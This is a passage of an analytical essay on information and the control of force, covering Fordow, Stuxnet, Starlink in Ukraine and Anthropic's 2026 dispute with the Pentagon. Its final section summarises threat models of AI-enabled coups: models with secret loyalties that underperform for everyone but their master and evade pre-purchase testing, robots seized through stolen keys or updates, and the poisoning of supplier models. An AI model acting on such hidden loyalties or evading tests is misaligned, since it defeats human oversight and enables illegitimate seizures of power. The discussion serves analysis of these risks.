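Of these cases, Fordow is among the clearest tests of whether information alone is enough to control violence. Israel knew about Fordow for more than fifteen years but lacked the force to destroy it, and the plant survived until the United States joined in with heavier bombs.

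The bombs also depended on information, though, and might have failed if the Americans had known only which mountain to hit. Iran had started building Fordow in secret, and Western governments revealed it only in 2009. General Dan Caine, America's most senior officer, said after the raid that two analysts had spent more than 15 years studying the site. They had identified its ventilation shafts, and the bombers aimed down two of them. Iran had tried to cover the shafts with concrete a few days before the raid, but the first bombs broke through.

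President Donald Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment plants. An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, the CIA's director said rebuilding would take years, and the Pentagon later settled on one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, thought Iran could have some centrifuges running again within months. These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because Iran could start a few cascades of centrifuges in a hidden hall long before it could rebuild a whole industry. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, apart from one at Isfahan that no inspector has seen.

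The bombs did far more damage in twelve days than Stuxnet did in years. But Iran's government counted more than a thousand dead, and Iranian missiles killed around thirty people in Israel. Stuxnet is not known to have killed anyone and did not start a war. In 2009, when an open attack looked much more dangerous to Washington, even a few months' delay may have justified the money spent on Stuxnet. That supports the margin version of the reduction claim, though only for attackers who would have settled for a delay.

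### The missing uranium

The bombing also left the attackers knowing less about Iran's programme than before. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to check the stock since, and by September 2026 the agency could not establish its size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Grossi said in July that the agency believed the stock was still at Iran's nuclear facilities, according to *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. But the whole stock would fit on a lorry or two, so the agency cannot be sure it is still there without an inspection.

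Iran declared the plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the war began. Diplomats told Reuters they thought it was in a tunnel network that the attackers bombed, but a senior diplomat said its location and condition were still unknown. Caine reportedly told senators that the Americans had not used their heaviest bombs at Isfahan because the tunnels were too deep.

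The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They struck mainly command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields, but Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the war also damaged nuclear facilities. This second war, eight months after the June 2025 strikes, would have been harder to justify if those strikes had resolved the nuclear issue.

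The most recent IAEA report, of 13 November 2026, shows no progress. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack. Since the June 2025 war, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" six days after the IAEA report.

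Iran has an obvious motive for keeping inspectors out, since anything they learn could help an attacker choose the next targets. It complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it knows confidential. The reward suggests that the United States lacks information about where to strike. It already has more than enough bombers, and adding another squadron would help little without that information.

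### The case against cyber power

Long before these strikes, several scholars had argued that hacking was a poor substitute for force. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke wrote that attacks over the internet mostly do temporary damage, which he called a "soft kill", and that this is useful only if the attacker follows it up, usually with ordinary military force. If the Japanese bombs at Pearl Harbor had only disabled American ships for days or weeks, he argued, Japan would have brought a total war on itself and gained almost nothing.

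Gartzke thought hacking was no better for making threats. To be believed, an attacker has to show that he can, for example, switch off the other side's radios, but the victim then learns what to repair. He called such abilities "use and lose", and contrasted them with stealth aircraft, which stay dangerous even when everybody knows about them. The raid on Fordow supports him, because Iran had known about the B-2 for decades and still could not stop it. However, Israel had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence. Gartzke concluded that hacking mainly helps strong states against weak ones, and that Stuxnet worked as well as it did partly because Iran could not answer with military force.

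In the same year Jon Lindsay reached a similar view by studying Stuxnet in detail. He argued that the attack was so complex that few could copy it, and that such weapons slightly increase the power of the strong. He also thought that hacking appeals most when deterrence is working, because attackers who fear open retaliation look for something quieter. Israel's decision to bomb Iran in 2025 fits this well, because by then Israel had badly weakened Iran's allies and air defences, which made an open attack less risky.

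Lindsay now sees Stuxnet as part of two decades of discreet campaigns, according to the Hertie School, a university in Berlin. This makes it harder to judge the operation by how many centrifuges it broke, because the attackers may also have wanted to gather intelligence inside Iran's networks.

Maschmeyer attributes the disappointing record of hacking to a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Intensity means the severity of the effects and the number of targets they reach, and control means control over both the hacked system and the consequences. Hackers have to find flaws in a system that somebody else designed and exploit them unnoticed. They make mistakes if they hurry, and hacking more machines makes them more likely to lose control or get caught. Stuxnet's makers achieved severe and well-aimed effects by taking years, and the operation was exposed when later versions spread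 more widely.

He tested the idea on Russian operations against Ukraine. Hackers spent 19 months preparing to cut off electricity in 2015, and Ukraine undid the effects within six hours. A second attack in 2016 took 31 months to prepare, and Ukraine undid it in 75 minutes. The NotPetya malware of 2017 took only six months to prepare and did lasting damage on a much larger scale, but it also hit many victims the attackers probably had not meant to hit.

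Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that this verdict ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that hacking can serve many purposes but becomes less effective the more urgent and important the goal is.

The bombing of Iran supports most of this case, but it also suggests that critics hold hacking to a stricter standard than bombing. Maschmeyer measures the speed of a cyber operation from when the hackers begin work. Measured the same way, the raid on Fordow was slower than Stuxnet, because the Americans had been studying the site since 2009. The real advantage of the bombs was that the same model could also hit Natanz, and then another country's bunker, whereas Stuxnet fitted one kind of plant. Stuxnet broke rotors beyond repair, while Iran may yet rebuild what the bombs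 destroyed, so temporary damage is not unique to code.

### What AI-assisted hacking changes

By 2026 AI systems could find software flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out much of an intrusion with little human help. Searching and programming therefore take less time, so hackers can move faster without giving up as much intensity or control as before. These abilities also weaken Lindsay's point about complexity, because a small group can now attempt operations that used to need a state's best programmers.

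Gartzke's "use and lose" argument is probably weakened most. An attacker who reveals one way into a network still loses it, but the loss matters less if he can find another within days. He could switch off one power station as proof, let the victim repair it, and threaten the next. Gartzke allowed that states with capable militaries could "reveal and replace" their methods. If replacements were easier to find, weaker attackers would gain some of the same ability, though they would still have to fear retaliation.

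The gain is smaller against a place like Natanz. Developing Stuxnet involved learning the layout of a secret plant and, reportedly, breaking real centrifuges as a test. Faster programming provides neither the plans nor the centrifuges, and someone may still have to carry the code into the plant. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before an attacker finds them, although industrial equipment often runs for years without updates.

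Faster hacking also doesn't let an attacker do more than the hacked machine is capable of. Maschmeyer points out that hackers can only produce effects through systems that computers control. Code can make a centrifuge destroy itself, but uranium in a sealed canister has no software to attack. (Someone who hacked a state's own missiles or drones could use them as weapons, which is a different problem.) No publicly known AI-assisted attack has yet damaged a defended nuclear programme on the scale of the June 2025 strikes. AI has made hacking a better substitute for force when the aim is to disrupt a network or threaten its owner, but it has changed much less when the aim is to destroy something buried under a mountain.

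### What full information would settle

States often threaten force to get a better deal without fighting, and in this kind of bargaining information might seem to matter more than weapons. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives a simple model in which two sides, A and B, divide a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b.

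Fighting is worth p − a to A on average, so A prefers any deal that gives it more than that. Fighting is worth 1 − p − b to B, so B prefers any deal that gives A less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between p − a and p + b to fighting. If each side's costs are 0.1, this range is 0.6 to 0.8 when p = 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.6 when p = 0.5. Since war always costs something, there is always a deal that both sides should prefer to fighting.

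One reason they fight anyway is that they disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at only 0.4. A will not take less than 0.6 and B will not give more than 0.5, so no deal satisfies both. If they shared their secrets and agreed on A's chance of winning, they could find a deal that does.

Neither side believes what the other says, because each gains by lying. A weak state wants to look strong, and a strong one may want to hide its best weapons until it uses them. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state is more convincing when it gives something up to back its statements, and Fearon's examples include building weapons and mobilising troops. So a state often needs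 force even to convey true information about its force.

Full information can prevent the war, but the settlement still depends on the balance of force. If A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and both sides know it, A has to accept about 0.2 less, and knowing more about B does not recover the loss. Deception can get A more for a time. If A's real chance is 0.5 but B believes it is 0.7, B might concede as much as 0.8, though it would concede no more than 0.6 if it knew the truth. Information can also change the balance of force itself, when better targeting or a successful hack raises A's real chance of winning.

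Even two fully informed sides may fight if the balance of power is about to change. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war because neither side can commit itself to a deal in advance. Suppose the prize comes up every year for ten years, and a war settles who gets it for all the years that remain. A's chance of winning a war is 0.7 now but will drop to 0.3 after the first year, when B will have a nuclear weapon. Attacking at once is worth 6.9 to A (ten times 0.7, minus the 0.1 A would lose by fighting). If A waits, it can get at most 3.8, made up of the whole prize in the first year and 2.8 from the other nine (nine times 0.3, plus the 0.1 B would lose by fighting). B would promise not to use its later strength, but A has no reason to believe that promise.

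Israel's leaders described their position in 2025 in much this way, although American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building a bomb. Inspectors could have helped settle who was right. They could also have checked whether Iran kept a promise to stop, but someone would still have had to be willing to punish Iran for breaking it.

Iran now faces a similar problem of trust. Showing inspectors its uranium would remove much of the uncertainty that makes another war more likely, but it would also reveal to the United States where to strike. Washington could promise not to use the information, but Iran has little reason to believe such a promise, because Israel attacked it in 2025 two days before a planned round of nuclear talks with the Americans.

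## Starlink, Anthropic and the armies that depend on them

An army that runs on a private company's network has to trust its supplier, much as Iran would have to trust an enemy's promise if it let inspectors back in. The supplier's owners may have their own views about the war. Such a supplier is a good test of whether controlling information is enough to control violence, because it controls command information and has no soldiers. SpaceX, the American rocket company, has several times decided which troops in Ukraine could use Starlink, its satellite internet service, and mostly got its way. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused in 2026 to let the US defence department use Claude for two purposes, and ended up outside the department's systems.

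### Starlink on the Ukrainian front

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled a satellite network run by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's army. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital affairs, publicly asked Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, for Starlink. Musk switched it on within hours. Starlink's terminals are dishes small enough for soldiers to carry. They connect to thousands of satellites in low orbit, and the connection is fast enough for live video. Drone crews streamed video to command posts so that officers could correct artillery fire as the shells landed. Later the army fitted terminals to naval drones and heavy bomber drones.

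By 2025 Ukraine had tens of thousands of Starlink terminals, about half of them from Poland. That March, Musk wrote that the Ukrainians' "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", though he promised never to do so. On 24 July 2025 a software failure partly tested his claim by taking Starlink down around the world for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, said it was down along the entire front. The front held, but the outage was short, came at night, and surprised the Russians as much as the Ukrainians, so it is weak evidence of what would happen in a week without Starlink.

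### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection near the coast and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage there. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active near Crimea, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it because SpaceX would then have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson accepted the correction. In both accounts a private citizen stopped an attack, but refusing to extend a service is different from cutting off one that soldiers already rely on.

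Musk refused because he feared that an attack on Crimea might lead to nuclear war. William Burns, then CIA director, later said there had been a genuine risk that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons that autumn. But the refusal only delayed Ukraine. Its naval drones reached Sevastopol on 29 October, and Russia later moved most of the fleet elsewhere.

The allegation about Kherson is more serious and less certain. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told a SpaceX engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was counter-attacking. Staff reportedly deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian troops lost their connection, artillery units struggled to hit their targets, and an attempt to surround a Russian force at Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the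 report inaccurate.

Ukrainian soldiers and officials complained of Starlink failures at the time, so some units almost certainly lost service. The cause is less clear. SpaceX was blocking the service in Russian-held territory to keep Russian troops from using it, so Ukrainian soldiers who advanced quickly could have moved beyond the coverage area without anyone ordering a shutdown. The blackout may have let some Russian troops escape and cost Ukrainian lives, but it didn't stop Ukraine from taking Beryslav and the city of Kherson in November. Ukrainian rockets had already wrecked the bridges that supplied the Russians west of the Dnipro river, and the loss of internet access didn't undo that damage.

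Musk later said that he would have activated Starlink near Crimea if the American president had ordered him to, but no such order came. At the time, the US government had no contract for much of the Starlink service in Ukraine. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had begun buying Starlink for Ukraine, which gave it a contract it could enforce.

### Cutting off the Russians

Russian troops also used Starlink, with terminals bought through other countries despite sanctions. By January 2026 they were mounting some on attack drones. Fedorov, who had just become Ukraine's defence minister, asked SpaceX to stop this. The company first cut off terminals that moved too fast to be on the ground. In early February it blocked every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a list approved by the Ukrainian government. Musk wrote that the first measures seemed to have worked. Russian military bloggers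 complained that units had lost contact with their commanders, and some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time also lost service.

Ukrainian forces then retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, their fastest advance since the summer of 2023, according to AFP's analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that maps the front. The institute thought Ukraine was probably exploiting the block in these counter-attacks.

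This comes close to the ideal test, since one side lost command information within days while both kept roughly the same troops and guns. But the Russian government was also slowing down Telegram, which its soldiers relied on for messaging, so Starlink was not the only link to fail. Much of that front also had no continuous line, and a map can show an army holding fields where it has only patrols. The block very probably hurt the Russians, but nobody can say how many of the 201 square kilometres it explains.

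The block is still impressive evidence for the margin version, because it took almost no resources. It was also about the most SpaceX could do. In the terms of Ukraine's nuclear dispute, the company could block but not launch. It could disrupt a Russian battalion's communications for a while, but it couldn't order the battalion to retreat. The Russians switched to radios, cables and slower satellites and kept fighting.

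### The intelligence pause of March 2025

The American government has also cut Ukraine off, and did so openly to change Ukraine's policy. After President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in the White House on 28 February 2025, Washington suspended military aid and then intelligence sharing. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, confirmed the intelligence pause on 5 March. Ukraine also lost access to commercial satellite images it received through an American government programme. On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine agreed to a 30-day ceasefire if Russia would accept one too, and the United States lifted both suspensions the same day.

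During that week Russian troops broke Ukraine's hold on Sudzha, a town in Russia's Kursk region that Ukraine had captured the previous summer. Ukrainian officers told reporters that many people had died because of the pause. The pause must have made it harder to aim long-range missiles and to see attacks coming. But Russian drones had been hitting the only good road into Sudzha for weeks, and the Ukrainian position was already failing before Ratcliffe spoke. The pause probably increased Ukrainian losses during the retreat, but the evidence does not show that it caused the retreat.

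The political effect is clearer than the military one. Ukraine wanted the service back and made a concession within a week, though its army was the same size as before. But Washington had also stopped shipping weapons, so this case can't show what withholding intelligence alone would have achieved.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The most detailed account of the dispute over Claude is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for a contract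 that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human supervision, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In a public statement, he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

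The department replied that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations a democracy's armed forces may carry out. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to Emil Michael, his under secretary for research, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. An officer facing an incoming missile would reasonably object to having to make that call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump's movement, likewise argues that such control creates operational uncertainty, because a commander can't plan around a tool if its maker reserves control over lawful uses of it.

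Both arguments have some force, and they are partly about different things. Anthropic probably knows more than the army about whether Claude can safely select targets, which is a technical question. But legislators, rather than Amodei or Hegseth, should decide whether the government may use AI to watch its own citizens. Congress could have settled that with a statute, which would have changed what "all lawful uses" meant and left Anthropic with less to refuse.

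### "Supply chain risk"

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept and made two threats. One was to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. The other was to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin's order points out that these threats conflict, since together they would treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and too valuable to do without.

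Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that needed time six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with criminal consequences if it was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue that year.

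The department's formal case was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. That would have given Anthropic the kind of power that Musk had over Starlink. But according to evidence that the government did not rebut, a deployed copy of Claude is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what soldiers type into it. The company's two bans were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing.

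The government then changed its argument. Its lawyers told Lin that the real worry was the next version of Claude, which Anthropic might secretly "poison" before delivering it. This argument is better because armies have to replace their models regularly and testing might miss a hidden flaw. But it applies to every company that supplies a model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model. Its case therefore rested on officials' distrust of Anthropic, and Lin thought their conduct was inconsistent even with that. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual skill at cybersecurity.

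### What the courts decided

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge his measures in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond. But she did not order the department to use Claude, noting that it was free to choose its suppliers and had ordinary ways of dropping one.

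Anthropic challenged the second designation, made under a 2018 law, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused in April to suspend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the department obtains vital AI during an active military conflict. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

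On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk to national security (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

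The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. So at the start of December 2026 Anthropic had one judgment in its favour and one against, and the one against was enough to keep it out.

The government has given up part of Hegseth's original claim, which was a ban on all business with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue would not stop defence contractors from using Claude in their other work. But contractors that had dropped Claude in March as a precaution were unlikely to return quickly.

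### How soon the Pentagon could do without Claude

By September Michael was saying that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had used Claude to analyse intelligence in Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir, but had moved that work months earlier. In early October Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report, described the change as complete. The replacement took about seven months.

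Michael said that troops preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok, from Musk's company xAI, much faster. Palantir's technology chief said that the switch had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had an interest in saying so, and no independent comparison has appeared. One official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems, but he attributed the difference to the government's restrictions on how staff could use its AI tools, not to the models.

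Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of Anthropic's politics. The Pentagon could correct this because several companies sold models of roughly similar ability. Anthropic could withhold Claude, but the Pentagon could still use another company's model for the two purposes Anthropic objected to. If every leading company had refused those two uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, change the law or compel one of the companies.

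### Notice, replacement and punishment

The Pentagon kept using Claude during the seven months engineers took to replace it. This suggests that a supplier's power over an army depends less on how long replacement takes than on how much of that time the army has to go without a working system.

Suppose an army loses 1 unit of fighting value for each day without a system, and needs 200 days to replace it. Its supplier demands a concession that the government considers as bad as losing 60 units. If the supplier can cut the service tonight, the army would lose 200 units if the government refused, so the government should give in. If the service continues for 180 days after the quarrel, the army would lose only 20 units, so the government should refuse and start looking for a replacement. The army's dependence on the system and the time needed to replace it are the same in both cases.

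Punishment works from the other side. A supplier who would gain 50 by cutting the service won't do it if the state can make him lose 100. The suppliers in these cases differed on all three points:

| Supplier and user | Could the supplier cut service at once? | How soon could the user replace it? | What the user's government could do to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and Ukraine | Yes | Not within months on the same scale | Very little without American help |
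| SpaceX and Russian units | Yes, and it did | Partly, with slower links | Nothing short of attacking satellites |
| US government and Ukraine | Yes, and it did | Partly, from European allies | Nothing |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | No | About seven months | Ban it, cost it billions, perhaps compel it |

Ukraine looked for alternatives. The European operator Eutelsat runs a similar network, but it has about 650 satellites against Starlink's thousands, and in the spring of 2025 it had fewer than a thousand terminals in the country. Ukraine's other protections were Musk's promise not to cut the service and other governments' payments for it. Neither would have stopped him from cutting it on a particular night, though breaking a contract with the Pentagon might have seriously harmed him afterwards.

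Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, argues that technology companies can now coerce states over decisions to use force, for instance by withdrawing services, and that smaller states are the most exposed. The cases here support the claim about smaller states better than the general claim about coercion. In 2022 Musk restrained one Ukrainian attack and perhaps interrupted another, which is real power over the use of force. But he had that power over a foreign government with no authority over him, and only while his own government chose not to intervene. His engineers, launch sites and licences were mostly in the United States, and by his own account he would have complied with an order from the president.

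### When a government needs the supplier's people

A state's power over a company has limits too, and Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion helps explain them. The US government could probably have used brute force, keeping the copies of Claude it already had and ignoring the contract, because the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who holds them can run) were on computers that Anthropic did not control. That would have needed nobody's consent, but the copies would have fallen behind newer models. To get the next model, trained the way the army wants, the government needs engineers to work on it, and if it coerces them, they can still resign or work badly. Perhaps this is why Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but banned the company instead.

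SpaceX would be even harder to punish. When Trump and Musk fell out publicly in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the company's government contracts. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials then reviewed the contracts and concluded that most were vital to the defence department and NASA. Neither side carried out its threats. The government could have hurt SpaceX more than it could hurt a foreign supplier, for instance by seizing the company's offices, but it could not have found another company to launch its satellites and astronauts at the same rate.

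The same may become true of AI companies. The government kept dealing with Anthropic over Mythos while telling judges that the company could not be trusted, presumably because nobody else had anything as good at the time. A company with a clear lead can more easily refuse the government than one of four companies with similar products.

So a supplier gains power over an army when it can cut off a service without warning, the army can't replace that service before the loss matters, and no government the supplier has to obey is willing to step in. All three conditions held for Ukraine in September 2022, but none held for the Pentagon in 2026. Even when they hold, the supplier mainly gains a veto. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic could have ordered a soldier to attack anyone, and neither was trying to take power for itself.

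Governments can weaken the veto by buying from several suppliers and insisting on copies that run on their own machines. The Pentagon now buys AI models from several suppliers, and it already had copies running on its own machines. Ukraine would presumably like to do both with satellites, but nobody else sells it a network of Starlink's size, and an army can't keep its own copy of several thousand satellites as it can with an AI model.

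## AI-enabled coups and armed forces that run on software

Unlike a supplier, a ruler can order soldiers to attack, but he needs some who will obey. Arendt wrote that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and that slave owners, whom their slaves always outnumbered, kept control because they stood by one another. She thought only robot soldiers could free a ruler from this dependence, since they could conceivably "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased".

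In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this idea in detail. They argue that advanced AI could help a very small group, or even one person, seize a state, including an established democracy. The AI they describe surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers completely. No such AI existed in April 2025, but they thought it likely enough within five or ten years to plan for.

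### Three ways to do without supporters

Forethought's argument starts from the same premise as Hume's. Armies need soldiers, governments need officials and economies need workers, so power is spread among many people who can refuse to cooperate. AI could make their cooperation unnecessary in three ways.

One risk is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce is openly built to obey one person or a small group. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country that fears war hurriedly buys robot soldiers, and its head of state insists that they obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders. A president could also use AI to replace civil servants who might have resisted an order or told a journalist about it.

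Another is secret loyalty, an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent operator. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the person most likely to create it. In this scenario, he first replaces his researchers with AI systems that follow his instructions. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that generation builds the same loyalty into its successors. Eventually the company's models help design military robots. The army tests the robots before buying them, but by then the models that helped design them have been working for years to pass such tests.

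The last is exclusive access, where a few people can use far stronger AI than anyone else. They could hack an army's robots, design new weapons in secret, or get better political advice than their opponents. Forethought expects access to narrow as training costs rise, as AI speeds up the leading company's research, and as governments merge projects for security. Companies may also keep dangerous abilities from the public and most of their own staff.

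Each of these makes the others easier. Openly obedient AI researchers can plant secret loyalties in other models. A secretly loyal model can do poor work for everyone except its real master, so only he has access to its full abilities.

| | People who could once have refused | What a plotter needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Soldiers and officials who receive the order | Authority over how developers train the systems, and the channel that carries orders |
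| Secret loyalty | Researchers and inspectors who might report it | Access to training data, training code or updates |
| Exclusive access | Hackers and weapons designers who would have to join | The model weights and enough computers to run them |

### Orders, updates and weights

A human soldier who receives an order can consider who gave it, whether it is legal and what his comrades will do. Once a robot's software has checked that an order is genuine, the robot's response depends on its model's weights. Those weights come from training, and anyone able to install an update can replace them. China's army spent about ten days lecturing its soldiers outside Beijing in 1989, with mixed results, whereas someone who controlled the updates for a robot division might change its behaviour overnight.

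Suppose 1,000 armed robots guard a capital and obey any order signed with a particular digital key. A plotter who steals the key from the defence minister commands the robots, though the robots themselves are unchanged. The key would be useless without the robots, but control of information comes closest to being sufficient for control of force in this setting. Moscow's launch codes gave it less control over the missiles in Ukraine, because those missiles still needed crews and the robots don't.

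The robots are this vulnerable only because their designers made them obey a single key. If orders required two keys, held by people who distrusted each other, stealing one would not give the thief control of the robots.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the state without anyone plotting to take it. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Police and soldiers are citizens too, and the chance that they will refuse orders limits what a government can do to everyone else. AI security forces would remove that limit, and each step towards them might look sensible, such as filling posts that nobody wants. Catching plotters would not stop this slower process. A government could come to power legally, years after its predecessors had automated the police, and no longer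 have to worry about refusals like those in Leipzig in 1989.

### How far armies have automated force

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that drones accounted for over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes by September 2026, and called for a new "Army of Robots" (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The figure is weak evidence of autonomy, because many of these drones have a human pilot.

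Some drones now choose what to hit. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined it and the remains of other drones, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI pick the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Ukraine has an interest in accusing Russia, but its own forces seem to be doing much the same. The Straits Times opinion article *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) describes reported strikes around Mariupol in June by Hornet drones that locked on to targets without human intervention. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, expects the war to make drones more autonomous.

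Even when a drone chooses its own target, people decide which side it fights for, because they launch it and choose roughly where to send it. If they refuse, it stays on the ground. None of these reports suggests that either army has given up that decision, so armies have automated aiming much more than they have replaced the people who must obey an order to attack.

Autonomy reduces the number of people who have to obey. If 10,000 drones need a pilot each, a plotter must persuade 10,000 pilots. If one officer can launch a hundred drones at a time, the plotter needs only 100 officers. Li Xiaoming guessed that about twice that many soldiers did most of the killing in Beijing. A plotter could therefore gain a lot from automation long before robots replaced the whole army.

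AI could also help people stage a coup by advising officers, without any robots. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, AI models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a few officers hack the AI adviser that most of the army uses and make it tell every commander at once that a coup has broad support and is almost complete. This would exploit the coordination among officers that decides many coups. The message might work less well than a television broadcast, because it would be private and officers could telephone one another to check it.

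### Planting a hidden loyalty and finding it

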